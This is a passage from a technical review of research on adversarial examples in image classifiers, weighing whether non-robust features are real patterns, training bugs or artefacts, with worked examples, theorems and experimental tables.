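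Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the analysis to every regression method that fits all training values to within δ (here a tolerance, not a probability). With normally distributed noise, the lower bound on the worst-case error contains a term that the best unrestricted methods avoid:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

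Here $\xi_i$ is the noise in the value at training point $X_i$, r is the perturbation size, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. An attacker who starts at x can move to the training point within reach that has the largest error. More training data put more noisy points within reach, so a method that fits all of them can become less robust as the sample grows. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

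### Wrong labels in digits and photographs

Sanyal and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the squares experiment. They made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, and flipped some of the labels. In the conference version of the paper, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) report that when the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, a network could not memorise the wrong labels and stayed robust. At a variance of 0.3, it began to memorise them, and its error under attack rose rapidly while its ordinary test error stayed very low. The length of training mattered here too. After 20 training steps, a network had learned the correct labels and had few adversarial examples. By step 160, it had also memorised the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples.

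The effect also appears on real images when some labels are randomised. Sanyal and colleagues tested three network designs on CIFAR-10 and found that error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly.

They also found that adversarial training resists memorisation to some extent. After they randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were wrong. However, 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training labels is 9,000, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted nearly nine in ten of the randomised labels.

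The standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain some wrong labels, and ordinary networks memorise them. But Sanyal and colleagues say that removing these labels would not make networks robust, because real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorising label noise alone would make them.

Paleka and Sanyal provide the most direct evidence on this point. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with each image labelled by majority vote of three people, which left about 9% of the labels wrong. A ResNet34 that fitted all these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Uniformly random errors at the same rate reduced robustness clearly more.

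The difference probably arises because people tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which few test images resemble. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled images had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. Uniform errors also affect typical images, which resemble many others.

If errors in 9% of the labels barely change robustness, the far fewer errors in the original labels probably explain little of the fragility of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Those few errors had not already done all the damage that label noise can do, because adding uniform errors reduced robustness further.

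Networks memorise rare but correctly labelled training images as well as wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to misclassify these rare images, which ordinary networks fit. Memorising an odd-looking cat can leave the classifier fragile around that picture, much as memorising a wrong label does. But it can also help the classifier recognise a similar cat in the test set, so removing this source of fragility may reduce accuracy.

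## Perturbations in directions where the data do not vary

A network trained on perfectly clean labels can still have a fault, because training adjusts only the weights that affect the loss. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are almost always black, with a value of zero. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the weights that multiply it have no effect on the loss and keep their random starting values. An attacker can then brighten that pixel so that these random weights affect the network's output.

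A quantity that has the same value in every image can't correlate with the label. Changing it neither adds nor removes a feature of the data, so a perturbation that fools a model only by changing such quantities is a bug by construction.

### A linear example

Suppose each input has 3,001 coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 3,000 are always 0. A linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. Each weight starts at +0.1 or −0.1, chosen at random. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the coordinate the weight multiplies, so training raises the first weight, say to 1, and leaves the other 3,000 unchanged.

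This classifier makes no mistakes on the data. The distance from an input to its decision boundary is the size of the total divided by the length of the weight vector:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3000 \times 0.1^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.18$$

If the unused weights were zero, the distance would be 1. The shortest successful perturbation changes the first coordinate by about 0.03 and each of the others by about 0.003. The unused coordinates produce 30/31 of the effect, so an attack that changed only them would have to be 0.183 long instead of 0.180.

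The same perturbation hardly affects a second classifier with different starting weights. Its unused weights have signs unrelated to those of the first classifier, so their contributions mostly cancel, and its total falls from 1 to about 0.97.

The relabelled-training test would also detect this fault. If an attacker changed only the unused coordinates and gave each input the opposite label, a new classifier trained on those inputs could learn only the reversed relationship between the first coordinate and the label, or the attacker's pattern in the unused coordinates. Neither would help it classify ordinary data.

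Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, removes the fault. Fitting the data increases the first weight again, but not the others. Once the others have shrunk to a hundredth of their starting size, the boundary is more than 0.99 away.

### A theorem for trained two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for a simple neural network. The network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights, which start as random normal values with variance 1/d. The output weights stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. All the data lie in a linear subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, so they do not vary in the remaining ℓ.

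As in the linear example, the part of each weight vector that points out of the subspace never changes. Suppose the network's output N(x₀) is positive for some input x₀ in the subspace. The attacker adds up the unchanged parts of the weight vectors, with a plus sign for units that lower the output and a minus sign for units that raise it. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so a step in this direction increases the input to every unit that lowers the output without increasing the input to any unit that raises it. If

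$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$$

then, with high probability over the starting weights, a perturbation z at right angles to the data changes the sign of the output, and its length satisfies

$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt{2}\;N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

Here k is the number of output-lowering units that are active at x₀. The direction is the same for every input with the same predicted class, and only the required length differs.

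If ℓ is a fixed share of d and k a fixed share of m, the bound depends only on the network's output, while the length of a typical input grows with √d. But the theorem guarantees little at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072 and the condition allows at most eight hidden units. If two of them count towards k and the output is 1, the bound is about 48, compared with a length of about 55 for an input whose values are around 1. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and in small experiments they saw the same effect in a five-layer network with every layer trained.

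They also analysed two remedies, starting with smaller weights (with a variance of about 1/d² instead of 1/d) and L2 regularisation, which in this setting acts as weight decay. With step size η and regularisation strength λ, L2 regularisation multiplies the unused part of each weight vector by 1 − ηλ at every step. Both remedies reduce the gradient at right angles to the data. In a test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights increased the distance to the decision boundary in directions outside the data subspace and made almost no difference within it.

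### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so its adversarial examples can't depend on data features. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that such examples are common in random ReLU networks whose layers are each much smaller than the one before. For most inputs x from any distribution, moving roughly ‖x‖/√d along the gradient changes the sign of the output. The proof counts sign changes rather than errors because an untrained network has no correct answer to compare against.

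Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs and showed that one gradient step is enough. For an input of length √d, the output and the gradient both have size around 1. The gradient stays almost constant over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is nearly linear near the input, and a step of length around 1 takes the output past zero. For 3,072 inputs, that step is about 2% of the input's length. Later proofs cover deeper networks (*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, 2021) and other activation functions (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022).

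These results show that a standard design with standard starting weights is fragile before training begins, but not that the fragility survives training, which changes the weights in the directions that matter for the data. Melamed and colleagues' theorem fills part of this gap, because the unused part of their trained network is still random. Their attack direction is essentially one that Bubeck and colleagues proposed for random networks, restricted to the unused dimensions.

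Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They rescaled the image vectors to a length of 28 and found adversarial examples within a few units of most of them. That agrees with their theory, but non-robust features could produce the same distances.

### On and off the manifold of images

Researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. The surface is curved, since real images don't lie in a flat subspace. Moving along it turns one realistic image into another, for instance by tilting a letter. An off-manifold perturbation moves an image off the surface.

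Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this idea on images of the letters A to J, which they generated from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and similar transformations. They therefore knew the manifold exactly. When they searched for the realistic letter closest to an ordinary adversarial example, they almost always recovered the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

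That is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise would do the same. For a given letter and font, the surface has only six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so over 99% of the length of a typical random perturbation lies outside it.

Their second finding is more informative. They also perturbed the settings that generate each image, such as its rotation, to find misclassified images on the manifold. Training on more images made these rarer, in step with test errors, but hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. More data evidently corrects mistakes about realistic letters without moving the decision boundary away from the manifold.

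However, an off-manifold perturbation can still contain a data feature. Suppose an attacker adds a faint cat-fur texture to a picture of a dog. The result is off the manifold because no real photograph looks like that, yet the texture helps identify cats in real photographs. The argument that such perturbations are bugs by construction holds only for directions in which the data do not vary around any image. On a curved surface, a direction that leads away from the data at one image may run along the data at another. Melamed and colleagues leave extending their theorem to curved manifolds as an open problem.

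### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a general explanation of why the decision boundary ends up so close to the data. They picture the images as a sheet in a higher-dimensional space. In the first phase of training, the boundary moves towards the sheet until the two nearly coincide. In the second, slower phase, the boundary forms shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. Shallow dimples are easier to form than a wall between the classes, but they leave every image close to the boundary in the direction perpendicular to the sheet.

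The two phases are visible in plots of small networks with two or three inputs. Shamir and colleagues also measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. This distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, but it was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks would suggest.

They also estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They split each perturbation into a part along the estimated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They measured how much the part along the manifold contributed to the change in the network's scores, and how much further an attack had to go if it could move only along the manifold. The "by chance" columns below, which are not from their paper, give the values for a locally linear classifier whose gradient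 points in a random direction in the space of n pixel values. These are k/n for the first measurement and √(n/k) for the second.

| Dataset | n | k | On-manifold share of the effect | By chance | On-manifold distance relative to an unrestricted attack | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 8% | 2% | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4% | 4% | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
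| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 2% | 2% | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Shamir and colleagues correctly conclude that networks change their classifications mainly through off-manifold changes, but almost all directions are off-manifold, and only the CIFAR-10 distance suggests that the network is more sensitive to them. The figures are roughly what one would expect if the network were about equally sensitive in every direction. Weights left over from initialization could produce this uniform sensitivity. In the MNIST classifier used here, weight decay would have shrunk a completely unused weight by only about 1% during training.

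Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain the relabelled-training test. Take two classes, cats and guacamole, and suppose the first network answers "cat" for anything above its boundary, which runs a distance h below the cats and h above the guacamole. The attack pushes each cat down by 2h and labels it "guacamole", and pushes each guacamole up by 2h and labels it "cat". In their account, the new network's boundary first follows the distorted sheet formed by these shifted images, then forms dimples of depth h back towards the original sheet. The boundary ends up where the first network's was, so the new network classifies ordinary cats correctly.

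If this explanation is right, passing the test doesn't prove that the perturbations contain data features. But other boundaries fit the same training images. A flat boundary at the original height of the sheet would separate them with a margin of 2h instead of h and leave the ordinary images exactly on the boundary. A boundary that bends the opposite way would also fit, but would misclassify every ordinary image. The explanation therefore depends on the new boundary staying close to the distorted sheet, as it is assumed to do in the schematic drawing.

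Nakkiran's perturbations also push images across the first network's boundary, so the drawing would seem to predict that a new network can learn from them, but it learns almost nothing. The model could perhaps accommodate this if those perturbations have no consistent "up" direction. Shamir and colleagues say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features, and they list transfer between networks as the main open problem. Leftover random weights can't easily explain transfer either, because they differ from one network to the next.

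### Estimating the manifold of real images

All such measurements on photographs depend on an estimated manifold, and the estimates are crude relative to the size of the perturbations. Shamir and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and its reconstructions were an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, while the adversarial perturbations had a length of about 0.30. Their reported mean squared error implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55 for pixel values between 0 and 1, but even that is nearly twice the length of the perturbations. Stutz and colleagues had similar trouble with photographs of faces, where most of their supposedly on-manifold examples looked unrealistic.

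A simpler estimate keeps only the directions in which the images vary most. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. But the images still vary slightly in the other 2,856, and a direction with little variance can be highly predictive. Suppose one of the 3,000 unused coordinates in the linear example were +0.01 for the first class and −0.01 for the second. This method would discard the coordinate because it would account for only about 0.01% of the variance, even though its sign would identify the class perfectly. An attacker could reverse the sign with a change of just over 0.01, so the coordinate would be a non-robust feature.

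This matters for Shamir and colleagues' suggestion that off-manifold dimensions correspond to the non-robust features of the 2019 paper. Directions in which the data never vary can't be useful features, but directions that an autoencoder misses can be. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) divides directions by variance rather than usefulness, and links vulnerability to ill-conditioning, in which training is much faster in some directions than in others. In the linear example, the gradient for a coordinate of ±0.01 would be a hundredth of that for a coordinate of ±1, so the smaller coordinate's weight could stay close to its random initial value even though the coordinate predicts the label.

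Later tests on photographs and similar data have given conflicting results. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, and concludes that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. Those attacks also rely on an estimated manifold, so some of the images may lie off the true one.

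In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated images of curves that either cross themselves or do not, so they could recompute the true label after every change. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these images reached 98.75% accuracy. Under the most effective attack along the manifold, its accuracy was 94.8%, and the errors tended to be close to the true boundary between the classes. A barely visible attack on the pixels, with an L2 limit of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, and nearly all the successful adversarial examples were off the manifold.

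This is the clearest evidence that a network can learn a task almost perfectly and remain fragile just outside its data, though it doesn't establish that the fragility comes from untrained weights. Training with random pixel noise made the attacks over 90% less effective. That fits the untrained-weights explanation, because noise makes the data vary in every direction and so forces training to adjust every weight. But noise also obscures faint patterns, which would make a network less likely to use non-robust features as well.

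## Testing non-robust features under other ways of training

Ilyas and colleagues judged non-robust features by how much they help networks that learn from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks can also use these features when they learn without labels, for example by filling in the missing parts of a picture, and found that they mostly can't. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning paradigm, meaning a training objective such as predicting labels.

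If this is right, an ordinary adversarial perturbation contains a pattern that all supervised networks can learn, so the perturbation transfers between them and passes the relabelled-training test. But the pattern matters only because of how people train classifiers, so it looks more like a bug in supervised learning than a feature of the objects in the images.

### Images with only one kind of feature

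To separate robust from non-robust features, Li and colleagues built new training sets with a method from the 2019 paper. Take a photograph x of a deer and a randomly chosen photograph of something else, say a ship. Let h(x) be a trained classifier's internal representation of x. The method changes the ship picture, now called $x_r$, until the classifier represents it almost as it represents the deer:

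$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert h(x) - h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The changed picture then gets the label "deer". The non-robust dataset uses an ordinary classifier and limits the total change to an L2 norm of 0.5. A person still sees a ship, and only the faint change matches the label. The robust dataset uses an adversarially trained classifier and does not limit the change, so the picture can take on the visible shapes and colours of a deer.

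Li and colleagues trained networks on both datasets in four ways. One was ordinary supervised classification. The other three were self-supervised, meaning the networks learned from images without labels. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs and other pictures different ones. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

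A self-supervised network, usually called an encoder, doesn't output class labels, so researchers evaluate it by linear probing. They freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its outputs, using labelled images.

### Relative usefulness

For this comparison, Li and colleagues define a feature as a filter g that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only the edges. Let $f_T^{(g)}$ be the encoder that paradigm T produces from the filtered images. The usefulness of g under T is the accuracy of the best linear classifier p on top of that encoder:

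$$U(g,\mathcal{D},T) = \max_{p}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,p\big(f_T^{(g)}(x)\big) = y\,\right]$$

Some paradigms give lower accuracy than others even on ordinary images. To allow for this, Li and colleagues divide by $U(\mathcal{D},T)$, the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches when it trains on unfiltered images. They then take the lowest result across all the paradigms:

$$RU(g,\mathcal{D},T) = \frac{U(g,\mathcal{D},T)}{U(\mathcal{D},T)}, \qquad CRU(g,\mathcal{D}) = \min_{T}\ RU(g,\mathcal{D},T)$$

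Suppose contrastive learning reaches 80% accuracy with ordinary images and 40% with filtered ones. The filter's relative usefulness under that paradigm is then 0.5. If its relative usefulness is 0.9 under the other three, the cross-paradigm value is still 0.5.

The table gives relative usefulness for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training images | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
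|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst case is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues give worst cases of 0.672 and 0.134, although the lowest values in their rows are 0.691 and 0.074. The gap is large with either pair of values. Supervised networks did slightly better with the non-robust CIFAR-10 images than with the robust ones, but all three self-supervised paradigms did far worse with the non-robust images.

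Li and colleagues call the self-supervised results "hardly usable", which is fair in practice, but the non-robust features kept some predictive value. Relative usefulness does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, a contrastive model classifies 78.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the same baseline applies here, a relative usefulness of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Even the lowest CIFAR-10 value, 0.307, is better than guessing if masked modelling classifies more than 33% of ordinary images correctly.

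### A faint signal on an unrelated picture

The settings for the two datasets suggest another explanation for the gap, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. The signal in the non-robust images is very small and is added to a picture of something else. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change with an L2 length of 0.5 makes up only about 0.1% of the squared variation in an image.

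In the earlier example of a ship labelled "deer", the faint deer signal is the only reliable guide to the label, so learning it reduces the loss in supervised training. In contrastive learning, the encoder only has to match two altered copies of the same picture, and the shape of the ship is enough for that. The random colour shifts may also obscure the signal. A masked-modelling network that ignored the signal would have only a slightly higher reconstruction error. An encoder trained in either of these ways could therefore discard the signal even if the signal identified deer perfectly.

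The linear classifier can't make up for this, because Li and colleagues trained it on the same images as the encoder. It also receives ships labeled "deer", and it can't learn to predict that label from an encoder that represents only the ship. Taken literally, the formula for U uses the linear classifier that does best on ordinary images with their true labels. With that classifier, the same encoder would probably do almost as well as an ordinary one, since it learned without labels from pictures that look almost exactly like ordinary photographs. The low scores in the table therefore measure whether an encoder preserves a faint signal beside a much larger one.

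The robust images avoid this problem because their changes had no limit, so the visible picture itself can match the label. When it does, any objective that encodes the visible picture will also encode useful information about the class. The two datasets differ both in whether the feature is robust and in how much of each image it occupies.

The Tiny-ImageNet results fit this explanation. Those pictures have four times as many pixel values, but the limit on the change was still 0.5, so the signal is smaller relative to the picture. Non-robust features were less useful there under every paradigm, including supervised learning, where their relative usefulness fell from 0.914 to 0.645. But telling 200 classes apart is also harder than telling ten apart, which may explain some of the drop.

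One control would be to add a faint pattern that everyone accepts as real, such as a dim outline of a deer with an L2 norm of 0.5. If self-supervised networks missed that too, their failure on non-robust images would be weak evidence about whether non-robust features are real. Limiting the robust images to the same small change would not be a good control, because robust features by definition need larger changes.

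### Features taken from self-supervised networks

Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by extracting non-robust features from self-supervised networks. For contrastive learning, they changed a starting image until the encoder's output matched its output for a chosen photograph. For masked modelling, they changed the image until the network reconstructed the chosen photograph from only some of the image's patches. For diffusion, they changed the image until the network's predicted noise equalled the difference between the image and the photograph.

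They started either from an unrelated photograph or from random noise. The table shows the accuracy of new networks on ordinary test images after training on each set. The dataset appears to be CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Source of the features | Starting image | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Noise | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
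| Contrastive | Photograph | 22.18% | 41.80% | 14.33% | 11.91% |
| Masked modelling | Noise | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Masked modelling | Photograph | 14.11% | 9.29% | 32.80% | 21.78% |
| Diffusion | Noise | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |
| Diffusion | Photograph | 12.47% | 9.86% | 18.25% | 39.41% |

In every row, the features were most useful in the paradigm they came from. The contrastive features that started from noise gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.71% under supervised learning.

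That result supports the paradigm thesis better than the earlier table does. Supervised training can pick up faint signals that predict the labels, and images made from noise contain no ship to compete with them. The supervised network had to move from noise-like training images to real photographs at test time, but so did the contrastive network, which did much better. The supervised network may, however, have fitted its labels in some easier way, such as by memorising the noise in individual images.

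The noise versions only partly answer the objection about signal size. When noise replaced the photograph, the accuracy of contrastive networks trained on contrastive features rose from 41.80% to 60.02%, as one would expect if the visible picture had been interfering. But the same replacement lowered within-paradigm accuracy by about eleven points for masked modelling and eight for diffusion. Li and colleagues also report no noise results for features taken from supervised networks, which are the basis of their main claim. All the non-robust images in their main comparison started from photographs. The missing experiment would train self-supervised networks on images that started from noise and carry features from supervised networks.

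Some features were also useful to networks trained under a different paradigm. The masked-modelling features that started from noise were nearly as useful to contrastive networks (21.65%) as to masked-modelling networks (22.19%). Those that started from photographs gave 21.78% accuracy under diffusion, about twice what guessing would give. Masked modelling and diffusion both train networks to predict pixel values, so the networks may well learn some of the same faint patterns.

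### Transfer between paradigms

If non-robust features are specific to one training paradigm, perturbations that use them should seldom fool networks trained under another. Li and colleagues first tested this by varying which loss the attack raised. They attacked two ResNet-18 encoders, one supervised and one contrastive, using both the classification loss and the contrastive loss on each. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Raising either loss had only a limited effect on the other.

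They then removed parts of the contrastive loss to see what prevented transfer. This loss normally includes random alterations of the image and a projector, a small extra network on top of the encoder. The simplest attack also dropped the comparison with other images and only maximised ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², the squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the original image x and the perturbed image x′.

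| What the attack tries to raise | Classification accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary images) | 78.51% |
| Contrastive loss with projector and random alterations | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss with projector only | 70.21% |
| Contrastive loss with random alterations only | 71.09% |
| Contrastive loss with neither | 59.76% |
| Distance between the encoder's outputs | 33.20% |
| Classification loss | 0.78% |

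The full contrastive attack lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while the distance attack, which also uses no labels, lowers it by 45. Much of the apparent separation between the paradigms therefore comes from the extra parts of the contrastive loss, and doesn't show that the paradigms depend on different features. Li and colleagues write that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute". The gap between 33.20% and 0.78% remains, but an attack that directly targets the wrong answer would be more efficient even if the features were the same.

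Their other transfer test kept the loss the same and varied the encoder. They added a linear classifier to an encoder from each paradigm and attacked each resulting model through its classification loss. For comparison, they included ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, all trained with supervision. Attacks transferred easily between these three supervised networks but poorly between paradigms.

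The networks in this comparison differ in more than how they were trained. The masked-modelling encoder is a transformer and the diffusion encoder is a U-Net, so both differ in design from all the supervised networks. Both also add randomness when they process an image, which could weaken an attack. The comparison between contrastive and supervised networks is the most informative because both used a ResNet-50, according to the main text (the appendix lists a ResNet-18 for contrastive learning). Attacks transferred poorly between these networks too, so how a network is trained evidently affects which attacks fool it.

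But that finding is consistent with bugs as well as shortcuts. Networks trained with the same objective may share faults, for instance because their internal representations have a similar geometry, and training with a different objective may produce different faults. The transfer test can't separate patterns that are useful only to supervised networks from mistakes that only those networks make.

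A brief search found no published reviews, replications or rebuttals of these experiments from 2024 to 2026. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the closest follow-up it found, applied a version of the relabelled-training test to classifiers that tell drones from everything else. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, the new classifiers did no better than chance on ordinary images. That limit lets each pixel value change by half its range, which people would easily notice, and overall performance improved as the limit shrank. The classifiers also learned from labels, so the experiment does not test whether non-robust features are useful under other ways of training.

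### Usefulness in every paradigm as a condition for being real

Even if the measurements are right, concluding from them that non-robust features are unreal requires assuming that a real feature must be useful under every training paradigm. Li and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing non-robust features to backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a meaningless mark, such as a small coloured square, to training pictures of one class. The network learns to associate the mark with the class, so the mark helps with classification even though it has nothing to do with the object.

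This comparison is incomplete because a backdoor mark predicts the label only in pictures that someone has tampered with. A network that learned nothing else would fail on clean photographs. Supervised networks trained on the non-robust CIFAR-10 images reached 91.4% of normal accuracy on clean photographs, so those photographs must contain something that matches the faint signal. The 2019 definition of a feature requires only that a pattern predict labels on new images from the same source, so the signal qualifies.

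Taking the minimum across paradigms is also a severe standard, because a feature scores low if even one paradigm misses it. Adding paradigms can lower the score but never raise it. For example, colour helps tell lemons from limes, but contrastive learning that randomly shifts the colours of its training pictures teaches the encoder to ignore colour. Colour would then have a low cross-paradigm usefulness, but this would not show that it is a shortcut of supervised learning.

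The condition is more informative when a feature meets it than when a feature fails it. A pattern that very different training methods all find is unlikely to be peculiar to any one of them. Robust features do well under all four paradigms, which is strong evidence that they are not specific to supervised classifiers. A failure under one paradigm is harder to interpret, because that paradigm may be unable to detect the pattern.

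Another test is whether a feature still works when the images change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelled-training test on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, using random target labels and an L∞ limit of 4/255. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the new network's accuracy averaged 59.2% across the classes, compared with 11% for guessing.

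Mouton and colleagues then tested networks on images altered by blurring, noise, JPEG compression and similar changes. On ordinary tissue images, a normally trained network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. On the altered images, the normal network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. They attribute the normal network's drop to its reliance on non-robust features. This is plausible, though adversarial training may also protect against noise and blurring more directly. On this evidence, non-robust features are real patterns in one collection of images, but they often stop predicting the label when the images change, even if the training method stays the same.

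### Artefacts as a third category

The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that some predictive patterns could be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument processes a signal from the world. For example, lens flare in a photograph is not random, since it depends on the light and the lens, but it is not part of the scene.

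Artefacts can carry information. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch because of the Doppler effect. A naive listener might think the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same principle to measure how fast something is approaching.

Buckner's closest analogy to a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one value to another, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot indicates where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there. Similarly, a non-robust feature could help identify the class of an ordinary image but give a badly wrong answer on a perturbed one.

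The idea fits Li and colleagues' results fairly well. An artefact of supervised training would appear in many supervised networks, so attacks based on it would transfer between them. It would also predict labels, so it would pass the relabelled-training test. Networks trained on another objective might not produce it.

But an artefact that helps a network classify new, unperturbed photographs meets the 2019 definition of a useful feature, whatever its origin. Calling it an artefact adds a claim about why networks respond to it and when it might mislead them. An adversarial perturbation that exploits it would still differ from Nakkiran's, from which new networks learned almost nothing.

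Buckner also admits that artefacts are hard to define. If an artefact is an unwanted effect of processing, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another. In a heart recording, the Gibbs overshoot might help separate the phases of a heartbeat, but an engineer who used the same recording to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

To identify which non-robust features are artefacts, Buckner proposes classifying them and finding out which network designs and training settings produce each type. Researchers did something similar for early image-generating networks, which often produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. They traced the pattern to the step size of one operation and reduced it by replacing that operation. Buckner suggests that sums of a robust, useful score and a fragile, useless one are probably unwanted artefacts, because the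 robust score alone would do at least as well. Collections of many weak features may be worth keeping, since together they can form a robust one.

He also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers approach the same question with several methods and trust the answers on which the methods agree. Li and colleagues' experiment is close to this proposal, although Buckner's version doesn't require every method to succeed. He gives the example of birds and other animals that have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. These animals can see contrasts in plumage that look bland to most people, and the contrasts are real patterns in the feathers even though human eyes can't confirm them.

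## Measuring how many ordinary attacks are bugs

Crawford and colleagues proposed a score for individual attacked images to estimate how many adversarial examples from an ordinary attack are bugs. The relabelled-training test can't provide this estimate because it evaluates a whole training set at once, and Nakkiran's perturbations can't because he designed them specifically not to transfer. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks looked like bugs when the perturbations were tiny, but hardly any did when the perturbations were larger.

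### The ensemble score

Networks with the same design and training data usually end up with similar decision boundaries, even if they start from different random weights. Crawford and colleagues assume that the boundaries are similar because the networks have learned the same features of the data. To score an attack on one network, they train four more in the same way and average the probabilities that the four assign to each class. They measure how much the attack changes this average.

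Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two lists of class probabilities, P and Q, whose average is M, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is zero when the lists are identical and greatest when they have no class in common. A confident ensemble produces larger distances between classes than a hesitant one, so Crawford and colleagues divide by a typical value:

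$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(F(x),F(x')\big)}{d_{y,t}}$$

Here F is the ensemble's averaged output, x is the original image and x′ is the attacked image. The divisor $d_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two unperturbed images, one from the true class y and one from the class t that the attacked network predicts for x′.

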